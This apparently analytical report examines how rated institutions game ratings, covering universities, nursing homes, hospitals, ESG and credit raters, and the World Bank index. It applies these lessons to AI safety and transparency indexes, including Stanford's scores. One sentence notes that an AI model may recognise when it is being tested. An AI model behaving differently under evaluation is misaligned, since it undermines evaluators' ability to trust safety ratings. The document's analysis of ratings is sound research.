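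Columbia University reached second place in the U.S. News ranking of national universities in September 2021, its highest rank ever. The university celebrated, according to its student news site Bwog. In *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's U.S. News Ranking*, published five months later, Columbia mathematics professor Thaddeus (2022) compared the university's figures with other records. Columbia had reported that 82.5% of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students, but Thaddeus estimated the share at 63% to 67% from the university's own class directory.

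U.S. News withdrew Columbia's rank after the university failed to substantiate some of its data. In September 2022 the provost admitted that the figures for class size and for teachers with the highest degree in their field relied on "outdated and/or incorrect methodologies", according to I Love the Upper West Side's *Following Controversy, Columbia Drops to No. 18 on U.S. News List*. The magazine had accepted the figures until a Columbia staff member challenged them.

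Columbia fell from second to 18th in the U.S. News ranking. I Love the Upper West Side reports that Columbia submitted new data, but Bwog reports that the provost had said it would submit none for that edition. U.S. News ranks even colleges that submit no data, according to TaxProf Blog's *Columbia's U.S. News Ranking Plummets From 2 to 18* (2022), so the new rank may rest partly on data from elsewhere. The drop therefore doesn't measure how much the earlier errors had raised Columbia's rank.

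#### Nursing-home stars

The US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs public health insurance for older people, gives nursing homes one to five stars. Independent inspectors visit each home, but the homes report their own staffing levels and quality measures. Only the top 10% of homes in each state can get five stars for inspection, according to Chief Healthcare Executive's *In reality, many of them are not really providing five-star services*. The self-reported measures can then add or remove a star.

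An extra star is valuable to a nursing home. A study by Werner and colleagues, cited by Brookings (2016), found that one-star homes lost 8% of their market share after CMS released the ratings, while five-star homes gained more than 6%.

Han, Yaraghi and Gopal (2018), in *Winning at All Costs*, looked for inflated self-reports among 1,219 Californian nursing homes between 2009 and 2013. They combined the star ratings with the homes' financial records and patients' complaints to the state. According to NIHCM Foundation's *Do Nursing Homes Inflate Their Medicare Star Ratings* (2017), they built a statistical model from homes with no sign of inflation and used it to predict the highest rating that each of the other homes could plausibly earn. They marked a home as a likely inflator if its actual rating was higher.

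They estimated that between 6% and 8.5% of the homes, or roughly 73 to 104, had inflated their reports. This is evidence of a pattern, but it doesn't prove that any particular home did so. A home might beat the prediction because it had improved in a way the model didn't account for, and a home that exaggerated only a little would go undetected.

Fordham's Gabelli School, where Han teaches, says his research inspired CMS to take steps to make self-reported data more accurate. If so, nursing homes faced weaker checks on their reporting for years after the ratings began in 2008.

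### Surgeons who choose their patients

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards showing how often heart bypass patients died. Deaths are much harder to misreport than staffing levels, but a surgeon can still influence the death rate by choosing whom to operate on.

Suppose a surgeon has 100 patients, of whom 90 have a 2% risk of dying in surgery and ten have a 12% risk. The surgeon can expect three deaths, a rate of 3%. By turning away the ten sickest patients, the surgeon lowers the expected rate to 2% without operating any better. A state can adjust its figures for how ill the patients are, but surgeons can still lower their rates by turning away patients if they notice risks that the adjustment misses.

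Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, tested for this with national data on older patients in the Medicare insurance programme. They compared changes in the two states with changes elsewhere over the same years. They followed patients at risk of needing heart surgery, whether or not they had an operation. A study of surgical patients alone would miss the people surgeons had turned away.

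Dranove and colleagues found that surgeons and hospitals selected which patients to treat. One benefit was that more of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for difficult cases, as NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients* notes. Overall, though, patients used more medical resources and had worse health outcomes, especially the sicker ones. The researchers concluded that the report cards had made patients and society worse off "at least in the short run". The study covers two states and the first years of publication, so surgeons and states may have adapted later.

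### Seals and grades that organisations pay to display

TRUSTe sold privacy certificates to websites, which displayed its seal to reassure visitors. The economist Benjamin Edelman compared certified and uncertified sites using data from automated tests for unwanted software and spam. He found that 5.4% of TRUSTe's certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of uncertified sites. The difference remained when he compared only complex commercial sites. BBBOnline, a rival certifier with somewhat stricter requirements, did better, and its seal had some limited value.

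A visitor who trusted TRUSTe's seal would have done worse than one who ignored it. Edelman attributed this to adverse selection. Sites that visitors had good reason to distrust gained the most from a seal, and TRUSTe checked too little to keep them out. The outcome was worse than in Lizzeri's model of a certifier that sells badges, where buyers learn nothing from the badge.

TRUSTe's seal concerned privacy practices, while Edelman's data also covered other bad conduct, so a site could follow TRUSTe's rules and still count as untrustworthy. Almost 95% of certified sites passed Edelman's test. The US Federal Trade Commission later brought a case over TRUSTe's checks.

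The Leapfrog Group, an American nonprofit, gives hospitals a safety grade from A to F twice a year, whether or not they ask for one. A hospital with an A can announce it in a press release for free, but it needs a marketing licence to display the "A" logo, according to The Leapfrog Group's *Licensure & Permissions*. When the grades began in 2012, the licence cost between $5,000 and $12,500. Clark (2012) reported that some hospital groups called this a conflict of interest, but also found that such fees were common among hospital raters.

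Hospital managers can have a personal stake in the grade. The Leapfrog Group's *Sponsorship Opportunities*, a brochure for potential sponsors, claims that 65% of the hospitals that answer its survey tie senior executives' bonuses to it.

A hospital with a disappointing Leapfrog grade may have a better rating from another organization to advertise. *Hospital Rating Organizations' Quality and Patient Safety Scores* compares Leapfrog's grades with the federal government's star ratings for almost 2,400 hospitals. The two ratings differed by at least one level for 70% of the hospitals, and by two or more for 25%. Of the 885 hospitals with a C from Leapfrog, 66 had five federal stars and 99 had one. The two raters measure different things, so the disagreement doesn't show that either is wrong, but a patient who sees only the advertised rating may get a very selective picture.

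### Grading hospitals that declined to take part

A rater that sells the right to advertise an A has a reason to award more of them. But Leapfrog, which grades hospitals, got into legal trouble in Florida for giving low grades. Insurers and other businesses also pay for its data, under contracts that ranged from $7,500 to $252,607 in 2022. According to an internal document, the data would be worth more if more hospitals answered Leapfrog's voluntary survey.

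In fall 2024, Leapfrog changed how it graded hospitals that didn't answer its survey. Five of these hospitals in South Florida, all owned by Tenet Healthcare, sued. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2026) described the change in its ruling of 6 March 2026.

Four of Leapfrog's 22 measures were in dispute: computerised ordering of medicines, bar-code checks on medicines, staffing of intensive care units, and hand hygiene. If a hospital didn't report these and had no recent score, Leapfrog had previously given it the average of similar hospitals on three of the four, which was generous to hospitals with poor procedures. Under the new rule, Leapfrog gave such a hospital the lowest score that any participating hospital had received on each measure.

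| Hospitals | Total on the four measures, out of 400 |
|---|---|
| The five hospitals in 2021, when they last took part | 370 |
| Average participating hospital, spring 2025 | 362 |
| Non-participating hospital under the new rule | 60 |

No participating hospital had received the lowest score on all four measures. The four measures made up 31% of a non-participant's grade, compared with 24% of a participant's, because Leapfrog left out three other survey measures and spread their weight over the rest. That 31% was based on scores that didn't reflect any measurement of the hospital. The five hospitals went from three Cs and two Ds in spring 2024 to three Fs and two Ds that fall.

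Expert witnesses disagreed about whether the rule caused the fall. Leapfrog's expert removed the four measures, gave their weight to the others and got the same poor grades. The hospitals' expert gave them the average score on every survey measure they hadn't reported, and reached a different conclusion. The judge, Donald Middlebrooks, wrote that the evidence didn't settle the question, though he leaned towards the hospitals.

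He ruled against Leapfrog mainly because of what it had told the public. Its website said that the grade reflected how well a hospital does on safety, not whether it completes the survey. Leapfrog explained the new rule on page 16 of a methodology document that only about 3% of visitors to the five hospitals' pages opened. Its chief executive, Leah Binder, had written that giving hospitals the lowest score would be "a major incentive to report to the survey".

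Leapfrog argued that hospitals decline to answer its survey because they have something to hide. Grossman and Milgrom's argument about sellers who don't disclose their quality would support this only if good hospitals could easily prove theirs. Leapfrog's chief executive, Leah Binder, estimated that the survey takes two weeks of staff time, and the five hospitals in the lawsuit had stopped answering it during the COVID-19 pandemic. The judge found no persuasive evidence that non-participants were less safe.

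The penalty seems to have raised participation, which went from 64% in 2023 to 73% and then 79%. But the judge found no evidence in the record that it made patients safer. It may have harmed some, since executives testified that patients had delayed treatment or gone elsewhere because of the grades. At West Boca Medical Center, the number of emergency patients who came on their own fell by about 15% from 2024 to 2025, while ambulance arrivals, where patients don't choose the hospital, fell by 3%. The comparison is useful, but it comes from the chief executive of a hospital that was suing.

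The court ordered Leapfrog to stop grading the five hospitals this way, withdraw three rounds of their grades and notify everyone who had paid to license the grades. Leapfrog then stopped grading non-participants nationwide. WUSF's *Florida hospitals surge to seventh nationally in Leapfrog's spring safety grades* (2026) reports that Leapfrog's spring edition listed about 450 hospitals as "Grade Not Assigned".

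In September 2026 Leapfrog asked a federal appeals court to overturn the ruling, arguing that its grades are opinions protected by the US Constitution, according to WUSF's *Leapfrog appeals judge's ruling for South Florida hospitals over safety grades* (2026). Binder warns in *Statement from Leapfrog President and CEO Leah Binder* that the decision puts ratings everywhere at risk, "from Amazon to Experian to Moody's to Yelp". In November Florida's attorney general filed a separate suit against Leapfrog and Binder over the low scores for non-participants, Gay (2026) reports in *Florida sues hospital rating group over allegedly misleading safety grades*.

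The Future of Life Institute also grades companies that ignore its survey, but its reviewers judge them on public evidence instead of assigning a preset low score. Companies that answer get a small credit, which is the only part of the grade that measures participation.

### Tests that improved the product

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, crash-tests cars and rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In 2012 it added a test in which only the outer quarter of a car's front, on the driver's side, hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour. Many cars did badly at first. According to the institute, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 models by 2016, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating.

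Carmakers had no similar reason to strengthen the passenger's side. In 2016 the institute crash-tested that side on seven small SUVs with good ratings for the driver's side. Only one would have earned a good rating. Three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one poor. This is the shift of effort that Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts.

Seven vehicles are too few to show how common the problem was. Some carmakers may also have prioritized the driver's side because the passenger seat is often empty. But a buyer who took a "good" rating to mean that the whole front of the car was safe would have been wrong about six of the seven.

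The institute began publishing passenger-side ratings in 2017 and soon required a decent result for its top award. Ten of the first 13 midsize cars it rated earned a good rating. The earlier seven vehicles were SUVs, so the figures aren't a clean before-and-after comparison.

Better crash ratings are also associated with fewer driver deaths in real accidents. In the institute's analysis, drivers of cars rated good in an older frontal test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. People who buy highly rated cars may also drive more carefully, but a stronger frame protects the driver regardless of why the manufacturer built it.

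Hospitals have improved in response to public ratings too. *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety* examines a voluntary test of how well hospitals' record systems catch dangerous prescriptions. It uses a regression discontinuity design, comparing hospitals just below a rating cut-off with hospitals just above it, which should be much alike apart from their rating. The lower-rated hospitals improved significantly more in the following year.

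Most of the improvement was in basic warnings, such as those for drug interactions and allergies. The hospitals made less progress on harder checks, such as whether a patient's total daily dose is too high. They may have started with whatever was easiest to fix, but a working allergy warning helps patients even if a hospital installed it to improve its rating.

### Conditions that separate the good cases from the bad

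The most important difference between these ratings is who supplies the evidence. Columbia and the nursing homes reported figures about themselves, and outsiders had to discover the problems later. IIHS crashes the cars itself, so a manufacturer can't improve the result by filling in a form differently. But independence from the rated party isn't enough. Leapfrog itself chose the low scores for hospitals that didn't participate, and patients could learn no more about safety from those scores than from a figure a hospital had invented.

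It also helps if the rater tests performance directly. The easiest way to improve a declaration, such as a privacy policy or a staffing report, may be to rewrite it, whereas the easiest way for a car to survive a crash at 40 miles per hour is probably for its maker to build it stronger. Surgeons' report cards used real deaths but still led to harm because surgeons could influence which patients counted, so a direct test works best when the rated party can't choose the cases.

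Even a good test needs regular revision. Carmakers had several years to strengthen one side of their vehicles before IIHS started rating the other. The institute then acted quickly because it had looked for the gap between the two sides. But a revision can also make ratings less informative, as Leapfrog's new rule in 2024 did for hospitals that didn't take part.

By these standards, Gray Swan and Artificial Analysis have an advantage over the Future of Life Institute because they test models themselves. The comparison with crash tests has limits, though, because an AI model, unlike a car, may recognise that it is being tested.

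## What happened when ratings began to steer money?

Investors rely on ratings of companies and bonds, and some consider how the World Bank has ranked a country's business rules. These ratings are a closer comparison than hospital grades or crash tests for how investors use AI safety grades. Researchers can also trace their effects in detail, because share prices and many funds' holdings are public.

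### Globes for investment funds

ESG ratings score companies on environmental, social and governance matters, such as pollution, the treatment of workers and business ethics. In March 2016 Morningstar, an American investment research company, used ESG scores to rate more than 20,000 mutual funds from one to five globes. It averaged the scores of the companies in each fund, then compared the fund with others in its category. The top 10% got five globes and the bottom 10% got one.

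Morningstar built the globes from public information, so a sudden change in investors' behaviour was probably a response to the rating and not to news about the funds. *Do Investors Value Sustainability?* (Hartzmark and Sussman, 2018) compares how much money flowed into the funds before and after the launch. Over the next 11 months, five-globe funds took in about 4% of their size and one-globe funds lost about 6%. The paper estimates that the rating brought a total of $24–32 billion into five-globe funds and took $12–15 billion out of one-globe funds.

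Whether a fund had two, three or four globes made no significant difference. Morningstar also showed each fund's exact score and percentile in smaller text, but investors seem to have largely ignored these. A fund just inside the top 10% therefore probably gained much more than a nearly identical fund just outside it.

Hartzmark and Sussman found no evidence that funds with a five-globe sustainability rating earned higher returns, though they had only 11 months of data. In a separate experiment, business students and online participants expected funds with more globes to earn more and be less risky.

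The effect on fund flows may not have lasted. Many funds gained or lost globes when Morningstar adopted a new method in late 2019, and *Investor Reliance on ESG Ratings and Stock Price Performance* (Rzeźnik, Hanley and Pelizzon, 2022) found no effect on flows from these changes.

### A scale turned upside down

The new method came from Sustainalytics, which supplies Morningstar's company scores. Its old scores rated companies from 0 to 100 on how well they managed ESG risks compared with others in their industry, and higher was better. The new score measures the risk a company has left unmanaged, on one scale for all industries, and lower is better.

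Shell and Microsoft both scored 75 under the old method. Under the new one, where a lower score means less risk, Shell scored 34 (high risk) and Microsoft scored 13.8 (low risk). An investor who didn't know the method had changed could have mistaken Microsoft's lower score for a sharp decline in its performance.

Morningstar and Yahoo Finance switched their websites to the new scores in October 2019, a year after Sustainalytics introduced them. Rzeźnik and colleagues followed 2,310 companies listed in the United States, whose average score fell from 50.51 to 30.38. They found that a fall of one standard deviation in a company's score lowered its monthly share return by 1.08%, after allowing for general market movements. The result was much the same for companies whose rank held steady or improved, for which a lower score was unlikely to be bad news. Herman Miller, for example, rose from third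 place to first, although its score fell more than any other company's.

Small investors caused most of the effect. On Robinhood, a share-trading app, the companies with the largest drops also lost the most shareholders. Large institutions didn't react, and short sellers, who profit when a price falls, bet against the small investors' mistake. Share prices recovered within five months.

Sustainalytics and Morningstar had explained the change openly, but many small investors apparently looked only at the number.

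### From values to financial risk

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) traces ESG ratings to the 1980s, when specialist raters helped investors, including religious organisations, screen companies. As this kind of investing grew, financial data companies bought the raters or took stakes in them. MSCI bought one in 2010, Morningstar took a 40% stake in Sustainalytics in 2017, and Moody's and S&P Global each bought one in 2019.

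*The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings* (Berg, Heeb and Kölbel, 2023) says that MSCI's rating covers risks and opportunities that are financially relevant to the company. For each of 37 issues, MSCI scores how exposed a company is and how well it manages the risk, giving more weight to issues it considers financially important. It then compares the result with those of other companies in the industry and assigns a grade from CCC to AAA, much like a credit rating.

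MSCI's ratings help investors judge whether environmental or social problems could cost a company money. But a factory might pollute a river in a country that will never fine it, and its customers might not care. The pollution harms people downstream but poses little financial risk to the company, so it should have little effect on a rating of financial risk. MSCI also compares companies within an industry, so an oil company can get a high grade by managing its risks better than other oil companies do.

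Morningstar still appealed to values in its sales language, describing its globes as helping investors "put their money where their values are". When Hartzmark and Sussman asked 482 people what sustainability meant for a company, 79% included its environmental practices.

Berg, Heeb and Kölbel identified ESG funds by words such as "green", "responsible" and "clean" in their names or descriptions. They compared five major ratings and found that only MSCI's explained which shares these funds held. An investor in a fund called "responsible" may therefore own companies that scored well for protecting their shareholders from ESG risks. MSCI describes its method publicly, but an investor who reads only the fund's name has no reason to look for it.

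### Why ESG raters disagree

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon compared six ESG raters' scores for 924 companies. The correlation between two raters averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 (1 is perfect agreement). The average for credit ratings is 0.99. The ESG raters agreed least about governance, with an average correlation of 0.30.

The researchers sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories, estimated how each rater combined them, and split the raters' disagreement into three parts. An invented example illustrates each part. One rater gives a company 80 for its treatment of workers, measured by how many leave, and 20 for its lobbying.

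| What a second rater does differently | Calculation | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (80 + 20) ÷ 2 | 50 |
| Scope: leaves out lobbying | 80 | 80 |
| Measurement: judges treatment of workers by court cases, and gives 40 | (40 + 20) ÷ 2 | 30 |
| Weight: counts treatment of workers three times as much as lobbying | (3 × 80 + 20) ÷ 4 | 65 |

Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement between the real raters, scope for 38% and weights for only 6%. So agreeing on a common formula would do little to make the ratings match.

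Part of the measurement problem was a rater effect, in which a company that scored well with a rater in one category tended to score well with the same rater in others. This effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores after the researchers accounted for the company and category.

Disagreement between ratings also weakens the incentive to improve. A company that cuts its emissions may go up in one rating and stay level in another, so its managers can't be sure that investors will notice. They may find it easier to focus on improving their score in one influential rating.

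### Whether the money changed companies' conduct

In theory, ESG ratings can influence companies in two ways. If investors prefer companies with good ratings, those companies can raise money more cheaply and grow faster, and companies with poor ratings have a reason to reform. Berg, Heeb and Kölbel looked for both effects after 4,679 changes in MSCI's ratings of 3,665 American companies between 2013 and 2020.

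ESG funds moved money in response to rating changes, but slowly. Two years after a downgrade, they held 13.1% less of a company's shares than just before it, and after an upgrade they held 17.1% more. In the year after a downgrade, a company's shares returned 2.37% less than expected. The researchers think fund managers used the ratings mainly to meet their funds' ESG rules, because managers who saw a downgrade as important news would have sold at once.

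The companies changed much less. Neither upgrades nor downgrades significantly affected how much they invested, and their environmental and social practices didn't change detectably. Governance improved after a downgrade and tended to slip after an upgrade, perhaps because governance reforms are cheaper and less controversial. The ESG funds owned less than 0.1% of the average company, so a stronger response might have required much more ESG investment.

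Some companies may respond by improving what they report. Cornaggia's *ESG Ratings Management* finds that when Sustainalytics changed its criteria, companies' reported performance changed in response, especially where investors or customers cared about ESG. But reported performance didn't predict real changes in behaviour.

Bams and Kroft (2023) distinguish the sustainability that companies promise from what they achieve, and find that the promised improvements had not appeared within 15 years. They argue that investors who favour high ratings hold portfolios less sustainable than the market as a whole, and that companies can get cheaper capital by inflating their ratings.

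### How much of the ESG evidence applies to AI

Fund investors' response to the globes is a warning about letter grades. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points and got the same C as Google DeepMind, which scored 0.27 points lower. If readers respond to AI grades the same way, OpenAI's 0.02-point shortfall matters more than its 0.27-point lead over Google DeepMind.

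AI ratings could also confuse people who compare numbers without reading what they mean. A high score on Artificial Analysis' index is good, but Gray Swan reports how often a model fails, so a low number is good.

Investors can move money between funds more easily than between AI developers. A saver can replace a one-globe fund with one of thousands of others, but the Future of Life Institute grades only nine developers. Some of these are private, and others, such as Google DeepMind and xAI, belong to larger companies whose share prices depend on many other things. Customers can switch models more easily than investors can switch developers, so if safety grades do redirect money, the effect may appear in sales before it appears in share prices.

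The finding on governance may apply better to AI developers. A developer can share details of its whistleblowing policy, as Anthropic and Google DeepMind did in 2025, much faster than it can learn to control highly capable systems.

Disagreement between AI raters is harder to assess because they rate so few companies. Much of it would come from differences in scope, since Stanford measures disclosure and Gray Swan tests models. A rater effect is also possible within the Future of Life Institute's index, because one expert may grade the same company in several domains. Anthropic's lead in most domains could reflect that effect, or it could mean that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals.

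Savers mistook ESG ratings, which measure financial risk, for a measure of good conduct. An investor who uses an AI safety grade to predict lawsuits or profits makes the opposite mistake, because the grade measures conduct.

### Credit ratings

A credit rating estimates how likely a borrower is to repay. Companies that issue bonds usually pay agencies such as Moody's, S&P and Fitch to rate them, and investors can read the ratings for free. This arrangement, called the issuer-pays model, funds ratings that few investors would pay for because others could easily copy them. But it also gives the agency a reason to please the company it rates.

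An agency that gave everyone a high rating would soon lose its reputation, and issuers would then have no reason to hire it. The risk of inflated ratings is greater when an issuer can go to another agency. In rating shopping, an issuer asks several agencies for their opinions and publishes the most favourable one.

Shopping for ratings can inflate them even if every agency is honest. Suppose that each agency's ratings are equally likely to be one step too high, correct or one step too low, and that agencies make their mistakes independently.

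| Agencies the issuer asks | Chance that the published rating is too high | Chance that it is too low | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 56% | 11% | 0.44 steps too high |
| 3 | 70% | 4% | 0.67 steps too high |

ESG raters have less of this problem because investors pay them, so who pays does little to explain why they agree with each other less than credit raters do. Creditworthiness is fairly clearly defined as the chance that a borrower will default, while people disagree about what good ESG performance is.

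#### A new competitor

Moody's and S&P long dominated the credit rating market, and politicians and regulators called for more competition. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that as Fitch became a serious third competitor, the two older agencies gave higher ratings. Their ratings also became less closely related to the interest investors demanded and worse at predicting which borrowers would default.

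In Lizzeri's model, competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything they know, but Becker and Milbourn's results suggest that competing for issuers' business can have the opposite effect. *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens*, published by Competition Policy International, quotes a passage saying that accurate ratings have "surprisingly few friends", since issuers want high ratings and investors don't want downgrades.

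Other researchers have questioned the result, because Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have risen anyway. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) allows for such differences between industries and finds no link between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings.

The evidence from ratings of governments is also mixed. According to *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?*, which covers 2000 to 2016, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. Pressure from regulators weakened any tendency to inflate ratings to win business. The effect of competition seems to depend on who enters the market and how closely regulators watch it.

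#### Ratings in regulation

Credit ratings also became valuable because regulators wrote them into rules. In 1936 American regulators barred banks from buying bonds that rating manuals classed as speculative. From 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission used ratings from agencies it recognised to decide how much capital brokers had to hold. The legal scholar Frank Partnoy argued that agencies were in effect selling regulatory licences.

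Suppose a rule makes an insurer hold $10 of capital for every $100 of low-rated bonds, but only $2 for every $100 of high-rated ones. If each dollar of capital costs the insurer 10 cents a year, the better rating saves it 80 cents a year per $100 of bonds. It saves this much even if it knows the rating is wrong. The insurer will therefore accept a lower interest rate on high-rated bonds, so the issuer gains from the rating too.

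Congress told federal agencies in 2010 to remove such references from their rules. By then, many private investment contracts also used the ratings.

#### What differs for AI

A developer can choose which rating to advertise, even though hiring a more lenient rater won't stop the Future of Life Institute from publishing a poor grade. When a developer picks the most flattering result from five ratings and many sub-scores, that result will often be partly due to luck.

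Outside testers that developers pay more closely resemble credit agencies, since a developer, like an issuer, can take its next contract elsewhere. If paid testers begin to issue public certificates, having more testers might lower standards, though the studies of Fitch conflict on this point.

Nobody could yet repeat Becker and Milbourn's test for AI, because AI safety has no agreed outcome as clear-cut as a bond default and there are too few developers to compare.

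The history of regulation probably applies to AI safety ratings better than the evidence on competition does, because it doesn't depend on who pays the rater. If a government bought AI only from developers with at least a C, a C would be very valuable to a developer with a D+, even if officials had stopped trusting the grades.

### The World Bank's Doing Business index

The World Bank, which lends to governments, published its Doing Business reports from 2003 to 2019. The reports measured the rules that affect small and medium-sized companies, such as those for starting a business or paying taxes, and ranked countries by how easy these rules made it to do business. The last report covered 190 economies.

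The World Bank had no explicit authority over countries' business regulations, but *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) argues that the Bank's Ease of Doing Business index gave it considerable influence over them. The paper uses media coverage and data on countries' reforms to show that governments changed regulations in response to the index. It also reports an experiment in which the ranking affected how professional investors saw opportunities in a country, and describes how India organised several government agencies around improving its rank. A government that expects investors to look at the ranking has a reason to improve its position, even if few of them do look.

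The Bank boasted that countries often designed reforms specifically to improve their ranks, according to Sandefur and Wadhwa in *Why the World Bank Should Ditch the "Doing Business" Rankings*. A reform adopted for this reason can still be good. Quicker registration, for example, helps new businesses. But the ranking focused on reducing the burden of regulation, so a government could also improve its rank by dropping a rule that protected workers or customers.

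Other indexes also included Doing Business data. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators* lists the World Economic Forum's competitiveness index and two indexes of economic freedom among them. An error in Doing Business could therefore spread to several rankings that looked independent.

#### How China moved up seven places

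While staff were preparing the 2018 edition of the World Bank's Doing Business rankings, the Bank's leaders were trying to persuade China to support increasing the Bank's funding. China was on course to rank 85th. Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities* reports that the law firm WilmerHale reviewed some 80,000 documents in an investigation for the Bank's board. WilmerHale concluded that senior leaders had pressed staff to improve China's position.

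According to press reports quoted by Niepelt in *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*, attempts to raise China's rank included adding Hong Kong's data to China's. When these failed, staff changed China's data on starting a business, legal rights for borrowers and lenders, and paying taxes. The World Bank's report ranked China 78th.

Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, thanked the director of its research arm for doing his "bit for multilateralism", according to the finance magazine CFO. He took this to mean not angering China during the negotiations. Georgieva, who later became head of the International Monetary Fund, said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role.

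WilmerHale also found irregularities in the data for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. People inside the Bank had reported the problems in June 2020. The Bank paused the report and then ended it in September 2021. The economist Paul Romer, who was responsible for the 2017 edition, writes in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that the findings justified his earlier concern about how easily people could manipulate the rankings.

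#### The successor

The Bank launched a replacement, Business Ready, in October 2024, which covered 50 economies at first and 101 in 2025. It gives separate scores for the quality of regulations, for public services and for how efficiently the system works in practice. Reuters journalist David Lawder reports that the Bank designed these categories to avoid the problems of the old ranking. Hungary, Estonia and Singapore each came first in one category.

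The new scores are absolute, so a country can see whether it has improved even if its neighbours have improved faster. The World Bank's *General Methodology* also promises stronger data safeguards, clear approval procedures and detailed public data that let others reproduce the results. If outsiders had been able to recalculate China's score in 2017, they might have noticed the changes sooner, but they could still have missed a false figure that staff entered at the start.

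Governments continued to advertise their ranks. AzRanking's *World Bank's Business Ready 2025 Report highly rates Azerbaijan's financial services* announces that Azerbaijan came first of 101 in one of the report's ten topics. A Philippine official said his country ranked 53rd overall and 26th for regulation, according to The Manila Times' *Philippines ranks 53rd in World Bank's 2025 business readiness report*. He also gave the country's regulation score, which had risen from 70.68 to 73.86 and is a better indicator of its progress than either rank.

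#### AI raters and the companies they need

The World Bank needed China's support, even though China didn't pay it for a rating. An AI rater that charges no fees can likewise depend on developers' cooperation, or on donors who own shares in those developers. The pressure at the Bank came from its own leaders, so an AI rater's staff may need protection from their managers as well as from the companies they rate.

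Much less tampering could change an AI ranking. In July 2026, Z.ai finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud. If four reviewers graded a domain and one raised Alibaba Cloud's grade by one 0.3-point step, the company's overall score would rise by 0.3 ÷ 4 reviewers ÷ 6 domains = 0.0125, about the size of that gap.

Nothing suggests that the Future of Life Institute has altered a grade. But the confidentiality that protects its reviewers from pressure would also make it hard for outsiders to notice if someone changed a grade between the panel's decision and publication.

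## Have AI safety and transparency scores already drifted?

Stanford's transparency index has drifted, mostly because the researchers redesigned it. A score of 60 in 2025 doesn't mean the same as a 60 in 2024, although the index kept its name and its 100-point scale. The Future of Life Institute's safety index is harder to judge, because readers can't tell from its published grades why a company moved up or down.

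A company's score can change for four reasons:

- better practice, such as paying outside testers for the first time
- more disclosure, when the company publishes something it already did or knew
- gaming, which raises the score without improving the quality behind it
- a changed method, when the rater alters the indicators, the evidence or the list of companies.

More disclosure improves what a transparency index measures, but on a safety index it may only give reviewers a better view of practices that haven't changed.

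### Three editions of Stanford's index

The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The first two editions used the same 100 indicators, but in 2023 the researchers searched for public information, while in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, which could include previously unpublished information. Wan and colleagues attribute much of the rise in 2024 to these new disclosures, which covered an average of 16.6 indicators per company. AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer each got about half their points from new information.

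The 2024 increase therefore came largely from companies disclosing more, which a change of method made possible. Some of the new disclosures were modest. For example, several companies clarified that they used no human labour to create training data.

Stanford CRFM announced in 2023 that later editions would adjust the indicators as the field changed. In 2025 the researchers kept nine indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones. Many became stricter. A company could previously earn a point by loosely describing what its model could do, but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Other changes made points easier to earn. Companies had to name only their five largest data sources instead of all of them, and could sometimes earn a point by explaining that another party held the information.

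Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Not scored | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | Not scored | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | Not scored | 55 | 18 |

The average for these nine fell from 55.3 to 49.2, or about 6 points, while the published average fell by 17. Most of the difference comes from changes in which companies were scored, so the published drop overstates how much less transparent AI companies became. Five developers averaging about 63 left the index, which lowered the overall average by 2.7 points. Four newcomers lowered it by another 8.5: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), and Midjourney and xAI (14 each).

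Some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs had reported training its earlier model on 1.2 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process), but gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. Meta still named the type of chip it used but no longer said how many. These reductions don't depend on how Stanford weighs or averages the indicators, but they are too few to show how much of the 6-point fall comes from companies' own choices.

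### What lies behind IBM's 95

IBM gained 31 points in a year, and improved in all three parts of the index.

| Part of the index | IBM in 2024 | IBM in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Data, computing power and other resources | 22 of 32 | 34 of 34 |
| The model and its release | 22 of 33 | 28 of 30 |
| Use of the model and its effects | 20 of 35 | 33 of 36 |

Because Stanford rewrote most of the indicators, nobody can divide the 31 points exactly among the four causes, but IBM's individual answers show that at least three contributed.

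#### Changes in practice

The IBM model that Stanford rated in 2024 was closed, but anyone can download the one it rated in 2025. IBM reported in Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* that it paid two security companies, Robust Intelligence and HiddenLayer, to attack some Granite models before release. A year earlier, it named no outside evaluation of its model's risks.

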